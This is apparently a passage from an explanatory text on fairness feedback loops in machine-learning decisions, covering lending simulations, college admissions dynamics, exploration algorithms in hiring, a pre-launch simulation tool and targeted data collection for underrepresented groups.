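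A disadvantaged group's average score can rise under a profit-seeking lender while another group's rises much faster, so these results do not show that such lenders serve disadvantaged groups best. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are less likely to cause harm when the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay. A rule that forces more lending may then correct the mistake, as it would have for group B in the selective-labels example.

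The model has only one round, and a rejection does not change an applicant's score. Liu and colleagues note that a rejected application can lower a real credit score, though by much less than a default does. They also suggest that a lender with a reliable model of these changes could aim for the highest average score it can afford, rather than use an equality rule as a proxy for that goal.

### When a fairer policy is better for both sides

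Two rounds of lending can also remove the conflict between profit and fairness. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, ask when a lender that gave fairness a small weight would have done better with a larger one. They compare policies that each offer the best available trade-off on old data, then measure each policy's results after it has changed the applicants' scores.

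The gain comes from applicants at the lender's break-even point. With the same profit of 1 and loss of 5, a loan to an applicant with an 83 per cent chance of repaying has an expected profit of zero. Suppose repaying it raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next loan to 90 per cent. That next loan has an expected profit of $0.9 - 0.1\times5 = 0.4$. The applicant has an 83 per cent chance of repaying the first loan, so approving it is worth about 0.33 to the lender. If the lender rejects the applicant, it gains nothing in either round.

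Valdrighi and colleagues proved that, under two main conditions, a small fairness weight is never the best choice, because some larger weight reduces the lender's loss or improves the worst-off group's result without making the other worse. The first condition is that approving disadvantaged applicants at the break-even point leaves them, on average, less costly to the lender than rejecting them would. The second is that fairness is Rawlsian, meaning that the policy tries to improve the result for the worst-off group.

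If fairness means narrowing the gap between groups, the policy may also reject more people from the advantaged group. The lender's gain from the disadvantaged group then has to exceed its loss from the advantaged group. The policy also must not help the disadvantaged group so much that it overtakes the advantaged group.

The simulation was based on American credit scores and had 500,000 applicants, 88 per cent white and 12 per cent Black. A default lowered an applicant's score by 150 points. The table shows the smallest fairness weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, for which no larger weight was better for both sides. It also shows the approval cut-off for Black applicants at that weight.

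| Points gained after repayment | Smallest fairness weight not beaten | Cut-off for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 |

On the old data, the lender's best cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants was unchanged in all three cases. When the policy was designed to narrow the gap instead, the white cut-off rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight close to 0.4. White applicants were the large majority, so the lender lost more on them than it gained on Black applicants, and it did best with no weight on fairness.

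The comparison counts only results after the scores have changed. At the break-even point this makes no difference, because the first loan costs the lender nothing on average. But lowering the cut-off from 655 to 550 approves many applicants well below that point, and the comparison omits the lender's losses on their first loans. A lender that counted both rounds would probably choose a smaller reduction.

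A lender's results can also improve because its decisions have harmed people. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which repaying a loan did not raise a borrower's credit score, but defaulting still lowered it by 150 points. As the lender gave more weight to fairness, Black applicants' chances of repaying fell. This did not benefit a lender that counted only profits and losses on its loans, but a lender that measured its accuracy appeared to improve, because many people who had defaulted became easy to reject correctly. Rising accuracy for a disadvantaged group is therefore weak evidence that a loop has stopped, unless the operator also checks what has happened to the group's members.

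### Gaps that return after a fair decision

Even a selection process that is fair in every round may need correction again later. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models two equal-sized groups that compete for college places over many generations. The college admits high achievers before low achievers, and high achievers from both groups have the same chance of a place. Attending makes a person more likely to be a high achiever in the next generation.

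Suppose 60 members of group A and 40 members of group B are high achievers, and a college has 50 places. It admits 30 from A and 20 from B, half of the high achievers in each group. Nobody has been treated unfairly, but A's extra places help it keep part of its lead. Pokharel and colleagues showed that such a lead eventually disappears if both groups benefit equally from college. The more valuable the college is, the longer this takes. Random differences keep creating new leads, especially in small populations, even if the groups start out identical.

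But if members of the leading group also get a slight extra boost, for example from better-connected friends, a lead that arose by luck can become permanent. The researchers present this as a source of the Matthew effect that needs neither initial inequality nor unfair selection. They did not model machine learning, but the retention loop behaves similarly when chance pushes it away from an unstable balance. Correcting such a system once would not be enough, because the next random difference could restart the loop.

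### Exploration in hiring

Fairness rules do not directly address missing outcomes. If an employer never interviews people with an unusual background, it cannot learn how well they would do. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested an algorithm that seeks out such people, using 88,666 applications to a large American company for jobs in consulting, finance and data science. The company rejected about 95 per cent of applicants based on their CVs, and about 90 per cent of interviews did not lead to a hire.

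They trained two algorithms on the outcomes of interviews from 2016 and 2017, then simulated their choices among later applicants. One chose the people with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \text{predicted chance of hire} + 1.96\,B.$$

The bonus $B$ is larger for applicants whose characteristics are rare in the existing records. Suppose the algorithm considers only one characteristic, and 50 of 1,000 past interviewees had it. The bonus is then 27 percentage points for people with the characteristic and 1.4 for everyone else. After another 150 interviews with such people, their bonus falls to about 13 points, because it follows the square-root rule for sampling error.

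Neither algorithm had a target for diversity, but their choices differed greatly.

| | Company's recruiters | Prediction only | Prediction with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or Hispanic share of those interviewed | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Share of those interviewed who are hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13 per cent of applicants. The prediction-only algorithm selected far fewer of them for interviews than the recruiters did, even though the researchers retrained it after every 100 applicants. Retraining could not correct its predictions about people it never chose. Both algorithms selected more women than the recruiters did.

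Exploration would produce fewer hires than prediction alone, about 27 rather than 32 per 100 interviews. Li and colleagues expect it to do better in the long run, because it learns about more kinds of applicant, but the 16 months of later applications were too short a period to show whether it does. The exploration bonus shrinks as records accumulate, so a group's larger share of interviews will last only if its members do well in them.

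The comparison with the recruiters is strong, but it is indirect because neither algorithm chose real interviewees. Li and colleagues used the results of applicants the company had interviewed to estimate how often similar applicants it had not interviewed would have been hired. These estimates would be misleading if recruiters had spotted good candidates using information missing from the records. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, so the researchers could check for this by comparing strict recruiters with lenient ones. The applicants strict recruiters chose were no better than those lenient recruiters chose, so the recruiters do not seem to have had much hidden information. Among borderline applicants, those the exploring algorithm scored highly were more likely to be hired and more likely to be Black or Hispanic.

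The simulation also limited what the algorithms could learn. If the exploring algorithm chose 50 theatre graduates but the company had interviewed only five, it learned from those five, whereas in real use it would have learned from all 50. Hiring decisions are also the company's own judgments, which may reflect its managers' biases. For the few employees with performance ratings, the algorithms' scores seemed to predict good ratings better than a model of the recruiters' choices did, but this evidence is noisy.

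Employers may not be allowed to use race or gender when choosing applicants. When Li and colleagues removed both from the data, the exploring algorithm still chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters had. It also had better hiring rates than a prediction-only algorithm with quotas for each group.

### Who bears the cost of exploration

The same method would have kept the lender from excluding group B in the selective-labels example. B had repaid 7 of its first 10 loans, and the lender required an estimated repayment rate of at least 80 per cent. If the lender had used an optimistic estimate, the observed rate plus 1.96 standard errors, it would have put B at 98 per cent and made the loans. After 100 more loans, it would have known that B was a good risk.

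But the lender would also approve applicants from a high-risk group until it had enough repayment data. Suppose another group repays 60 per cent of the time and has repaid 6 of its first 10 loans. The optimistic estimate is 90 per cent, so the lender approves the next 100 applicants and 40 of them default. The estimate falls to 69 per cent, and the lending stops, only after these defaults. If the lender had recalculated after approving 25 people, the estimate would have fallen to 76 per cent after 10 defaults, so smaller batches can reduce the harm from exploration but cannot eliminate it.

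Interviews are well suited to random exploration because a failed one takes only an afternoon of the applicant's time and some staff time, while a failed loan can damage a borrower's finances for years. Valdrighi and colleagues mention the ethical objection to random exploration in bail decisions, where chance could decide whether someone goes to jail. Releasing extra defendants would also expose people who had no say in the experiment to the risk of new crimes.

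The 40 borrowers who defaulted would be left with debts, while the information from their loans would improve the lender's later decisions, which may benefit other people. A lender could limit this harm by offering small first loans or by not reporting early defaults to credit bureaus. It would still learn whether people repay, though repayment of a small loan is weaker evidence about a large one.

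### Freezing the model, or testing the loop before launch

An operator can also target the third premise by not retraining. Li and colleagues note that companies commonly train a hiring model once and keep using it. This prevents new gaps in the data from reaching the model, but the model keeps its original errors and cannot adapt when applicants change. In another simulation, Li and colleagues varied applicants' chances of being hired over time and found that algorithms with exploration learned about the changes more effectively.

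Operators who want to retrain can first simulate what would happen. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. A developer supplies a dataset, a fairness requirement and a rough description of how decisions change people, such as the number of points a default takes off a credit score. The tool then simulates many random histories for each design, with or without periodic retraining. It runs simulations until the average result is fairly precise, and ranks the design choices and outside conditions by their effect on long-term fairness.

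Suppose a lender starts with equal approval rates for two groups. If one group defaults more often, its credit scores fall faster. Rejected applicants may also apply elsewhere, and the credit checks lower their scores further. A test on launch day would not reveal these effects. The tool is meant to help developers identify which uncertain quantities matter enough to monitor, without requiring them to predict the future accurately. For example, a wrong guess about how many points a default takes off a score matters less if the developer has tried a range of values. The tool cannot reveal the effects of a reaction that the developer left out of the description.

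### Collecting the missing data

Targeted data collection removes the last premise by adding data for a group from outside the product. In one example of the retention loop, the two groups are at −1 and +1, the loss is squared, and each group gains 1,000 newcomers per round. The larger group has 2,000 users and the smaller has 1,100. If the operator pays 900 more people from the smaller group for examples, both groups count equally in training, the shared answer moves to 0, and about 37 per cent of each group's users stay. In the next round the groups have 1,736 and 1,405 users, so the operator needs only 331 extra examples, followed by 122 and 45 in the two rounds after that.

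Balancing the groups costs less each round because newcomers arrive in equal numbers and old imbalances fade once both groups have the same retention rate. Buying about 1,400 examples would close nearly all of the gap. If the operator stopped buying early, the remaining difference would start growing again by about 10 per cent a round, because an equal balance is unstable at this rate of departure. If users were less patient, the balance would be stable and the operator could stop buying.

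In this example, the larger group's risk rises from 0.50 to 1 while the smaller group's falls from 1.66 to 1, because one answer has to serve both groups. Collecting more data avoids this tradeoff when the problem is sampling error, or when the model has enough capacity to learn both groups' patterns.

In a 2025 experiment on Kinyarwanda speech, the first 50 hours of new recordings, under 4 per cent of the total, produced about 85 per cent of the fall in Whisper's error rate. A developer with a fixed budget could probably help more people by collecting 50 hours in each of several neglected languages than by collecting 1,400 hours in one. The benefit would vary, since Whisper needs far more data for some languages, such as Ewe. The experiment did not test whether better recognition brought speakers back to a product.

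Data collection also has to supply what is missing. Some people disguise their natural speech when they talk to devices, so a developer that wants to capture it has to record them elsewhere, as Howard University and Google did. In the pseudo-labelling test on online comments, extra human labels helped more than balancing the data. Blattner and Nelson found a shortage of information about each minority applicant for credit, so a lender that added a million more thin credit files would still have nearly the same gap in accuracy.
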